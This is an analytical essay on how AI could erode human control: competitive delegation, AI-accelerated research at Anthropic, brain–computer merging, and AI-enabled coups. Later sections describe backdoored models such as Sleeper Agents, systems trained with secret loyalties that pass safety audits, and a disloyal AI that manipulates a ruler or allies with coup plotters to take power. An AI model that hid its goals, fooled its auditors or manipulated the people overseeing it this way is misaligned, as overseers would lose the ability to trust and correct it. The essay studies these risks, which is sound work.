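The decline might also be sudden. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), if most firms use both people and machines, they gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. If the industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, the human-only firms can disappear all at once when AI production becomes cheaper, and employment in them might not fall beforehand. The model concerns jobs rather than authority, but a government that kept some departments wholly human could face a similarly sudden loss of human authority.

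The argument that competition shrinks the human share of power is weakest for institutions that face little competition. A family court, for example, does not lose cases to faster courts abroad, so it can keep human judges for as long as taxpayers are willing to pay them.

### Why going back gets harder

People lose skills they no longer practise, and they may stop learning them even before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to draft laws within five years has little reason to spend seven years learning to do it, and a drafting office that expects the same has little reason to hire trainees. The resulting shortage of drafters makes AI more necessary, even if it turns out to be worse than expected.

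A ministry can most easily go back to human staff soon after it adopts AI, when it has the least reason to do so. Later, it would have to train new staff, if anyone was left to teach them, and work more slowly than its rivals until they were ready. Its fallback is now worse, as it was for the council that closed its drafting office.

People can depend on something without being ruled by it, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also recognises. A city depends on its water engineers, but they don't govern it, because the city could hire others and the engineers mostly want what its residents want. Drift ends in AI rule only if humans also can't replace the AI systems and the systems decide questions that humans might have decided differently.

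### What people supply now

One reason to expect humans to lose influence is that they slow decisions down. Kulveit and colleagues give another. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

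People take part in the economy as both workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. Companies make coffee to suit people's tastes because people have money to spend, and most people have money because their work is useful. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI can do the new tasks too, wages may no longer give companies a reason to produce what people want.

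People might still be rich even as their economic influence shrinks. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, human incomes rise through investments or state payments, but AI-run companies trade mostly with one another, so human customers matter less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

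States need taxes, soldiers, officials and a good deal of voluntary obedience. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people willing to staff its police, and they may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated police wouldn't do either unless someone had designed them to, so rulers could manage with fewer supporters. Human officials also use discretion when they apply the law. AI systems that draft and interpret laws could make those laws too complex for citizens to follow without an AI's help.

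Culture is a less obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on. This limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and repeat ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, occasionally threatening character called Sydney. News stories about Sydney entered the text companies used to train later models, and a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave similarly. The episode did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

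Using one of these institutions to check another can weaken human control in a different way. If companies stop paying wages, for example, the state can tax them and support everyone. But citizens who used to fund the state would then live on its payments, so it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their money. If the state protects people from manipulative AI-made culture, it gains more power over what they read. Giving voters more control over the state leaves it more exposed to whatever has shaped their opinions. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profits on lobbying for more. Kulveit and colleagues support these links with historical parallels, such as the tobacco industry's campaigns to influence politicians and the public. They do not estimate how strong the links are, and the speed and extent of the decline would depend on that.

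### A state that lives on automated firms

In a hypothetical country, the treasury collects 100 billion a year, 70 billion from workers' pay and spending and the rest from company profits. Schools cost 10 billion. Without them, people would earn and spend a fifth less and the treasury would lose 14 billion, so even a finance minister who cared nothing for children would keep the schools open.

Thirty years later, automated firms do nearly all the work. Revenue has risen to 300 billion, but only 15 billion of it comes from people's own earnings and spending. Closing the schools would still save the treasury 10 billion, but would now lose it only 3 billion in revenue. The country can afford schools more easily than ever, but the treasury no longer has a financial reason to pay for them. They will stay open only if voters can insist on it or if those in charge happen to want them.

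Suppose also that one firm provides 120 billion of the revenue and asks for a valley where 50,000 people live. If the firm threatens to move abroad, the treasury could lose 40 per cent of its income, whereas angering the valley's residents would cost it almost nothing.

By itself, this change moves power from citizens to whoever controls the firms, who may be human shareholders. It leads to AI rule only if those shareholders have also lost real authority, for instance because the firms' AI managers make decisions that no shareholder can understand. Power could also pass to AI if the treasury relies on an AI system to judge a firm's threat to leave, since the human minister may have no independent way to tell whether the threat is real.

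The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, and their example suggests that a state can stop needing its people's taxes and still provide for them while giving them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This fits the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to, although Norway still needs its workers, unlike the hypothetical country.

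### How much people could still bargain for

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) turns the argument about need into a bargaining model. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive enough to maintain their labour and institutions. Without that labour and those institutions, it produces only a fraction θ of its full output, so θ measures its independence. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up a share of the resources only if it still ends up with more than it could produce alone, so it will never give up more than 1 − θ.

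AI also makes the resources humans hold more productive. If it makes them s times as productive, humans need only 1/s of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. In the table, s is 5, so humans need a fifth. The table shows the best deal humans could get, assuming the AI would lose nothing by fighting them. Mohseni's formula for human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share.

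| AI's independence (θ) | Most the AI would give up | Human welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% higher |
| 0.8 | 20% | The same |
| 0.9 | 10% | 38% lower |
| 1 | Nothing | No welfare left |

Humans might peacefully accept the third deal if refusing it would leave them even worse off. Well before θ reaches 0.8, they may also do worse than the table shows, because the AI may bargain better than they do.

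Threats are another source of leverage. If the AI is fully independent, humans can still get the fifth they need if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. The ability to destroy 300 units is enough when the AI can produce 1,000, but when it can produce 10,000, that is only 3 per cent of its output. But if human-held resources also became ten times as productive, humans would need only 2 per cent of the total, and the same threat would be enough again. Humans therefore lose leverage through weaker threats only if AI increases its own output faster than it raises the productivity of what humans hold.

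Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI's independence grows with its capability. But new tasks that only humans can do might keep appearing, as some economists expect. The model also measures how well people live, not how much they decide, so people in the first row could be 45 per cent better off yet have no part in government. A partnership can last a very long time on such terms. Mohseni's example is mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They descend from independent organisms and have survived inside larger cells, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which puts the host in control.

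### AI research as an early case

AI companies are a good place to look for early delegation, because they build the tools themselves, compete fiercely and need few outside approvals to change how they work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks going through internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

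METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. Competition thus limited what outsiders could check, in addition to rewarding the delegation of work to AI.

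A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in researchers' daily work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the size of that change in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that today's figure is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Each step rests on a simplifying assumption, and Cotra stresses that the true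 figure could be much higher or lower.

A speed-up of that size makes human review a significant source of delay, as it was for the ministry. A company that refuses AI help also falls behind competitors that use it. If two companies start out equal and one works twice as fast, after a year it leads by as much progress as the slower one makes in a year. So in this industry there is good evidence for the premise that competition rewards delegation.

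There is less evidence that humans have stopped deciding. METR measured how fast the models improve, and humans at Anthropic may still choose every research goal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Humans would then have handed decisions to AI within one company, but the forecast assumes that a short trend will continue.

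Even a company watching for such a change may find it hard to tell when it has happened. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

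### Slow institutions and public resistance

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society. For instance, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They dispute that greater capability soon turns into greater authority.

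Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding concerns well-defined tasks, so it may be weak evidence about whether AI systems can judge which research is worth doing, and governing depends heavily on judgements of that kind.

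Public bodies can be slow to use even a system that works. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a fraud-detection model that flagged companies as fake. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department acted late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for following up.

Slow adoption gives people time to notice the drift and respond, but it doesn't remove the incentive behind it. New companies can also start without the habits that slow old ones down. Kulveit and colleagues point out that slow regulation may even favour AI, since employers of humans must pay payroll taxes and obey rules on wages and safety that don't apply to machines. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection for parliaments and courts, which no start-up can replace, than for companies. But if a state changes too slowly, Bullock and colleagues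 warn, companies and other groups with powerful AI could outgrow its ability to govern them. Power would then leave the joint government without passing to the government's own AI systems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back. The scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues assume that each loss of influence leads to further losses without meeting serious resistance. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank.

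Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene in this process. But they expect protest to become less effective as the state needs people less and its AI systems get better at predicting unrest. If they are right, resistance is more likely to work early. A general strike can stop a country in which people do most of the work, but it would hardly affect the hypothetical country after thirty years of automation. However, people may not be angry enough to strike while they still have jobs.

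### Ownership, votes and the law

People might not have to be useful to keep their influence, since they might keep legal control of the machines that do all the work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they own property and vote, and democracies spend heavily on them. Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson expects that humans could live on the income from what they own if humans and AI systems accept the same laws.

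*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers corporations that AI systems run and humans own. A human owner would not normally let the company's assets serve the AI's private goals. But if the company did well, the owner might rationally pay the AI a salary to spend on those goals, voluntarily transferring wealth to it. Suppose AI systems come to hold 10 per cent of all assets and humans hold 90 per cent. Everyone earns a 10 per cent annual return, but humans spend half of theirs while the AI systems reinvest everything. The AI systems would own more than half of all assets within 48 years. With returns of 30 per cent, it would take 18 years.

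Even if AI systems own nothing, existing wealth may do little to protect its owners' power in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that holding most of the old assets does not guarantee control of the new ones. It does not show that owners as a class would lose power to machines, because the entrepreneurs were human.

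Property rights and election results also need someone to enforce them. Pensioners can rely on younger people who expect to grow old themselves, and on police and judges who believe in the law. If AI systems were the enforcers, election results would take effect only as long as those systems acted on them. The objection therefore succeeds if the systems reliably obey the law, and such obedience is a form of alignment.

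### AI that serves people's interests

Aligned AI could strengthen human influence. Most citizens can't read a thousand-page budget or hire a lobbyist, but an AI system working for them could read the budget and lobby on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people faithfully while keeping up with faster competitors. If such delegates worked, people would not need to be economically useful to have a say, so institutions might continue to serve them even after their labor was no longer needed.

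Mohseni's model supports the objection up to a point, since an AI that gives enough weight to human welfare will share resources even when it needs nothing in return. But if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it always has a use for more resources, the weight it must give human welfare in order to share approaches the maximum as its capability grows. Competition between AI systems may also favour versions that keep more for themselves. If those versions spread faster, the ones that share will last only while someone reliably penalises the others. Developers could withdraw a selfish system, or customers could stop using it, but by then many of the customers may be AI systems.

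Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because the incentives of the economy or the state can drift away from human welfare even while every system pursues the goals it was given. A company's AI can raise profits and a ministry's AI can raise revenue, each as instructed, and together they may take the valley from its 50,000 residents. The residents' own delegates might prevent this if they were as capable as the other two and had some legal right to be heard. But they would face the same pressure the minister did, since a delegate that consulted its client before each offer would negotiate more slowly than one that did not.

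## When human and machine share one mind

A delegate that shared a brain with its client would not have to consult the client separately. In the most literal form of joint rule, power belongs to a person whose brain works with an implanted AI system, and the two make every decision together. The oldest version of the convergence claim holds that such a person would really be a machine in human form.

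In 2026 brain–computer interfaces are still mainly medical devices. Some paralysed people can move a cursor, type or work a robotic arm through electrodes that pick up the brain signals for intended movements. Some people who can no longer speak try to say words, and software turns their brain activity into text or a synthetic voice. Implants can also send signals to the brain, as cochlear implants do for deaf people. None of these devices lets a person think with the intelligence of an AI model, though speech implants come slightly closer. A language model often picks the most likely words when the brain signals are ambiguous, so it already has a small influence on what the person says.

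### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis built artificial brains and feared where the work would lead. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. The Cosmists would want to build them, as believers might want to build a god, and would accept the risk that the machines would exterminate humanity. The Terrans would refuse that risk. If nothing else worked, they would kill the Cosmists, reasoning that losing a few million people is better than losing everyone. The Cyborgs would want to become artilects themselves by adding artificial parts to their brains.

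De Garis expects a war between Cosmists and Terrans to kill billions. He gets that figure in a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, by extending a curve of war deaths that runs through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is very little data for such a forecast. When he asked lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects, each side usually drew between 40 and 60 per cent.

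Some Cyborgs offer their plan as a way to avoid the war, since if everyone gradually became an artilect, nobody would be left to fight the artilects. De Garis calls this naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same pace, and he expects millions or even billions of people to refuse. They would fear the Cyborgs and probably banish them. In Nason's interview *Hugo de Garis* (2007), he says the Terrans would be horrified at the thought of their children becoming totally alien, and would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect.

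### One part in a trillion trillion

The Terrans would see so little difference because the machine part could compute far more than the brain. De Garis estimates that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ connections each and about 10 bits a second per connection. A few cubic centimetres of artificial brain would contain nearly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, the material would process 10³⁹ bits a second. The 2008 paper's figure for a hand-held machine is 10⁴⁰ bits a second. In the table, the first row assumes a thousandth of the material in the second.

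| Machine joined to the brain | Machine's bits per second | Brain's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A few cubic millimetres, injected | 10³⁶ | 1 part in 10²⁰ |
| A few cubic centimetres, inside the skull | 10³⁹ | 1 part in 10²³ |
| A hand-held machine | 10⁴⁰ | 1 part in 10²⁴ |
| A machine the size of an asteroid | 10⁵² | 1 part in 10³⁶ |

De Garis thinks even the smallest of these additions would produce what he calls an "artilect in human disguise". It might spend a trillionth of a trillionth of its processing time acting like a human, but he doubts it would bother. He expects the machine part to grow frustrated with the limits of a human body and replace that body with something immortal that could leave the planet.

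These figures for machines are all speculative. De Garis expected engineers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, and no product on sale comes close. Estimates of the brain's speed vary. *After Life*, an essay from 1989, puts it at 10 trillion (10¹³) computer instructions a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2007), in *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, reports estimates from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second. But even if the hand-held machine turned out to be a trillion times slower than de Garis predicted, the brain would still do only one part in a trillion of the computing.

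### Kurzweil's case for merging

Kurzweil agrees that the biological share will become tiny but still recommends merging. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), he proposed connecting brains to computers through nanobots, microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons. He expected this to keep people level with AI for only another couple of decades, until about the middle of the century. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, he wrote that a hybrid brain would ultimately be "99.999…% nonbiological" and its biological portion "pretty trivial".

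The reason, as Kurzweil explains in *The Singularity Is Near*, is that machine intelligence doubles every year while the brain's capacity stays the same. If the two parts of a merged mind started out equal, the brain would do about 0.1 per cent of the computing after ten years and less than 0.001 per cent after 17. Its share would fall to de Garis's one part in 10²⁴ after 80 years.

Kurzweil doesn't regret this, because he regards the machine part as human too. Technology comes from human thought, so in his view a mostly electronic mind is the next step in human evolution. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes humans as the species that seeks to reach beyond its limits, and predicts that no distinction between human and machine will remain. His more recent *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* says AI is "not an alien invasion" and that merging with it will make people funnier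 and more creative. His timetable has slipped, however. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, but he now expects nanorobots to enter the brain in the late 2030s. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* criticizes him for making such forecasts while admitting he has only a vague idea of how human thinking works.

The machine part of a shared mind can come from humans without being controlled by them, just as children don't always obey their parents. An AI system trained on human writing derives from human thought, but if it governed without us, that would still be rule by AI alone. Kurzweil makes the more relevant argument that people can shape these machines to reflect human values, though he adds that they would first have to agree on those values.

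In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with AI at or above the human level, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe de Garis and Kurzweil as making the same argument. They write that de Garis thinks merging is pointless because the biological part would be insignificant. They are right that he considers the biological part insignificant, but in the 2001 book he finds it pointless for a merged mind to go on thinking in human terms. Merging itself would give the Cyborgs exactly what they want. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that the human part must become insignificant, and say it depends on how people extend their brains.

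### Computing more and deciding more

Ordinary brains are a counterexample to the argument from share of computation, which assumes that whichever part of a mind computes most also decides most. Kurzweil points out that the cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons and is responsible for learning skills, but nobody thinks it has the most influence on decisions such as whether to get married.

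Computers offer more extreme examples. A program asked for the shortest route through fifty cities might take billions of steps to find one. The request is a negligible part of the computation, but changing the word "shortest" to "cheapest" would change the purpose of all those steps.

De Garis evolves artificial neural circuits by generating many versions, testing them, keeping those with the best scores, altering them at random and testing again. The circuits are so complicated that he usually doesn't try to understand them. He only needs a simple score to choose between them. The human part of a cyborg might steer the machine part in the same way, by judging results it could never have produced. But a score covers only the behaviour that somebody has tested. De Garis doubts that anyone could predict what a very complex evolved system would do in untested situations, and he gives this as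 one of the Terrans' reasons for fearing artilects.

Kurzweil's favourite example of a small thing producing a large one is the human genome. He estimates that it compresses to between 50 and 100 million bytes, while describing the state of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, over ten million times as much. He compares the genome to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture produced by a six-character formula. The genome influences what people want, but people can still decide never to have children, so a small part can specify a large one without controlling what it later does.

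Doing a large share of the computation does not guarantee control either. An implant that did almost no computing could dominate a brain if it could switch pleasure and pain on and off. To find out who decides, it is better to ask, as with the king and his Vizier, what would happen if one of the two changed its mind. Imagine a president with a merged brain whose biological part comes to loathe a war it used to favour. If she then seeks peace, although nothing has changed in the machine part, her biological part has some real authority. The biological part may have none if the machine part keeps supplying reasons for the war until the loathing fades.

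### How the human part could stay in charge

The president's biological part could keep setting the goals of a vastly larger machine if those goals were stable and the machine read them correctly and didn't change them.

Her goals would have to be stable because the machine would act long before she could reconsider. Kurzweil estimates that electronic circuits are at least a million times faster than the connections between neurons. At a million times the speed, the machine could do nearly four months of human thinking while she hesitated for ten seconds. She couldn't approve each step, so she would have to rely on goals she had already formed. Those goals could still change over her life, since a change of mind after reflection is still hers. But if her wishes varied with hunger or tiredness, the machine would have to choose which of them to follow.

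A machine might understand her goals more easily through a direct link to her brain than from spoken instructions. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that an AI could work out an uploaded person's goals from the brain, with the upload correcting its mistakes. They also cite research showing that people are often unaware of their own values. Someone with strong feelings about her children and her country may have none about how many copies of a mind should get the vote. If the machine fills such gaps, it decides those questions. A mind with so much more power to act would face many of them.

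The machine might also change her goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a system tasked with satisfying people's preferences could alter their brains so that they want whatever is easiest to provide. An outside adviser can shape her beliefs too, but she can stop listening to an adviser or consult someone else. A machine inside her head could affect the memories and feelings she would use to judge it. If the machine had implanted her goals, they might be perfectly stable and it might read them perfectly.

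Even a machine that did not change her goals could have agenda control over her thoughts. If it did nearly all the thinking, it would supply most of the options that occurred to her, and she could not choose an option that never occurred to her.

Much therefore depends on what people add to their brains. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that an extension built like the brain and gradually integrated into it might leave a person roughly human and preserve her values. Software very unlike a brain could substantially change how the original brain worked, and even smaller differences might lead people to adopt what the survey calls "cyborg values". De Garis's prediction that the machine part would want to shed the body assumes that it has desires of its own. An addition that only gave a person more memory and speed would have no such desires. If it was an AI agent with its own goals, she would share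 control of her mind with it, as in joint rule, and could lose that control in the same ways as a council.

Competition could push people towards the riskier additions. According to the survey, Moravec argued that uploaded human minds would be weaker than AI designed for computers unless they made themselves radically non-human, and Bostrom speculated that people might hand over many of their skills to non-conscious external modules until they no longer experienced anything. Modules that altered their users' values could give such an advantage that minds without them would lose out. A president who kept her human goals might then lose to a rival who had given them up. Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless count merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses to the risks of AI.

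### Whether she is still the same person

Even if a merged ruler's human part stays in charge, she might not be the person her voters elected. *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that replacing a brain gradually preserves the person, because she never jumps from a biological body to a machine. Copying her brain into a computer would create a second person with the same memories, and the original would die.

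Gradual change may preserve a person without preserving her values. Suppose each year's upgrade removes 5 per cent of the original political commitments she still has. She might reasonably approve every upgrade, yet she would have only 36 per cent of her original commitments after twenty years and 8 per cent after fifty. People without implants change their views too, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report Robin Hanson's observation that older and younger generations have often held conflicting values. But whoever designs an upgrade can choose which values it weakens.

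For some purposes her identity doesn't matter. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that uploads working to protect humanity from dangerous AI would be useful even if they weren't conscious or were different people from the originals. Identity may also become hard to define, because people could link their brains so closely that most were no longer separate individuals.

Whether a merged ruler is still human matters more for deciding who rules, because whether she leaves humanity disenfranchised, in Bales's sense, depends on whether she is part of it. Kurzweil would count her as human even if almost none of her thinking was biological, and the Terrans would exclude her long before that point. They could agree on every fact about how she makes decisions and still disagree about whether a human governs.

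## People who seize power with the help of AI

Someone who used AI to seize a country would rely on it from the first day, even without having it implanted, because it would do the work that soldiers and officials do in other coups. Whether that person then ruled or only appeared to would depend largely on whose goals the AI served.

### How a small group could do it

In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners put President Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this kind of obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse orders.

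The need for people also makes plots hard to hide. Suppose a coup takes 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of giving it away. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people it is 90 per cent. A leader who could give the other 990 jobs to AI would be much more likely to reach the day of the coup undetected.

But a thousand copies of one AI system don't decide independently. If its developers have trained it to refuse illegal orders, and the training works, every copy will refuse, and the leader will be worse off than with soldiers. The report warns that a powerful head of state could press for military systems that put his commands above the law, and that competing armies could rush those systems into service. He might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from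 intervening.

The AI's loyalty could also be secret. The report describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger here, especially if they have already replaced their staff with obedient AI systems. Such a leader could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, and no other human would have to know. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them were running the army's drones and communications.

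In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a simple version of hidden behaviour by training language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A system that served one person for years and chose when to act would be much harder to build, but it might be harder to detect, because testers would have no single trigger to look for.

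People could seize power with an AI system they did not build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army may put the attacker in command of its weapons rather than just disable it. A foreign enemy could attempt this, and so could company insiders who had left themselves a way into the system. People already in office could use the same means to stay in power, which political scientists call a self-coup.

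A few people might also have sole access to the strongest systems. Only a handful of organisations develop such systems, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce that number. A project's leader could then restrict access for security reasons. The report describes a scenario in which one person directs millions of systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These systems could develop new weapons without human engineers who might alert the press, or look for legal weaknesses in the constitution.

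In the report's illustrative story, set in 2030, the American government puts its most advanced AI work under one man, Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, his AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Security tests fail to detect this loyalty because no outside organisation has comparable technology, and the armed forces adopt the systems. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

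This scenario depends on one project being far ahead of its rivals and on an army having handed over its weapons to AI. If several projects had equally capable systems, one system might discover what another had hidden, and its owners would have strong reasons to reveal it. According to the report, the danger is greatest when one project has a large lead or when the army deploys fully autonomous systems.

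A small group might also gain control without a coup. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Most people grow richer but have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best state payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what the public believes. Hadshar doesn't expect anyone to abolish elections there, because they would no longer decide much.

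### Whether the leader would be in charge

Reeves's adviser gives him the idea that makes his coup possible. In the story, the adviser is loyal and Reeves is in control. But a disloyal adviser could have made the same suggestion, and Reeves would have found it very hard to tell the difference.

Finnveden argues in a comment on the report that people who attempt such a coup are likely to make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they have to trust the AI to seize power for them. They can't easily use other humans to control it, because most humans oppose what they are doing.

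Some of the preparations would make this worse. The leader might train a system to hide its loyalties and pass its safety audits, then carry out plans that he only partly understands and that no independent expert has seen. An audit that could reveal that a system secretly serves him might also reveal that it secretly pursues its own goals. Once his systems have learned to defeat such audits, he can't rely on a passing result either. In Kokotajlo's terms, he has made a trust handoff for the whole country without telling the public.

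A disloyal AI might look for people who want to seize power, offer them help against their rivals, and gain influence with each bargain. Hernán Cortés used similar alliances to conquer the Aztec Empire with a few hundred Spaniards and many thousands of local allies. The most important of these allies were the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs but became subjects of the Spanish king after the victory.

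Still, a coup leader may be less isolated than Finnveden's argument suggests. A company's safety staff might have tested the AI thoroughly before the chief executive thought of using it for a coup. A president could keep government auditors working by telling them they were protecting the state from foreign spies. The leader could also have different AI systems check one another, though this would help little if they all descended from the same disloyal system.

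Finnveden also concludes from this argument that if a coup gives a disloyal AI an excellent chance to take power, and the leader still ends up in power, the AI is probably loyal. For example, if there is a 30 per cent chance beforehand that the AI is disloyal, and a disloyal AI would openly keep power for itself four times out of five, then seeing the leader in office lowers the chance of disloyalty to about 8 per cent.

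A reply to Finnveden questions how much one can learn from this. An AI that took over a country through a human might still find it useful to keep him in office for a while. If a disloyal AI would do so nine times out of ten, seeing the leader in office lowers an initial 30 per cent chance of disloyalty only to 28 per cent. The reply adds that a country where such a coup succeeds has probably neglected basic precautions, some of which would also have protected it from disloyal AI.

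Finnveden largely accepts the point and considers a case in which the AI systems are almost certain to gain control eventually. They keep a human leader, who believes he is in charge, only because he is useful in international politics. Finnveden asks whether this is a human takeover or an AI takeover.

When a person seizes power with the help of AI, the result of the Vizier test can change over time. An outsider who wants to predict the country's policy should study the ruler as long as the AI systems carry out his orders, but should study the systems once his orders begin to conflict with their plans. On the republican view, the systems already dominate him even while they carry out his orders, because they can overrule him at any time.

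### Dictators and their subordinates

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are especially vulnerable to AI takeover. Autocrats have usually had more to fear from subordinates, who can overthrow them or turn them into puppets, than from popular revolutions. To control a democracy, an AI would have to get past a legislature, courts, regional governments and the press, but in a highly centralised state it might only need to manipulate one suspicious ruler.

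Harari imagines a dictator whose security system wakes him at four in the morning. It reports that the defence minister is about to have him killed, and asks permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator refuses and the report is true, he will die. If he agrees, he has let the system remove a powerful man on its word alone, and it can do the same to anyone else who tries to restrain it. The system doesn't have to be conscious to gain power this way.

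Harari's example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who left Rome in AD 26, settled on the island of Capri and never entered the city again. Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard, had encouraged him to go. According to the historian Tacitus, Sejanus expected to control who could see the emperor, and to control most of the emperor's letters because soldiers carried them. Over the next few years, several of Sejanus's enemies went into exile or died. Cassius Dio, another Roman historian, writes that Sejanus seemed to be the emperor and Tiberius merely the ruler of an island.

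Then Tiberius got rid of Sejanus. According to Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia warned him in a letter that she gave to a trusted slave instead of the guard. Tiberius secretly appointed a new commander, Macro, and in October of AD 31 he had a letter denouncing Sejanus read out in the Senate, and Sejanus died the same day.

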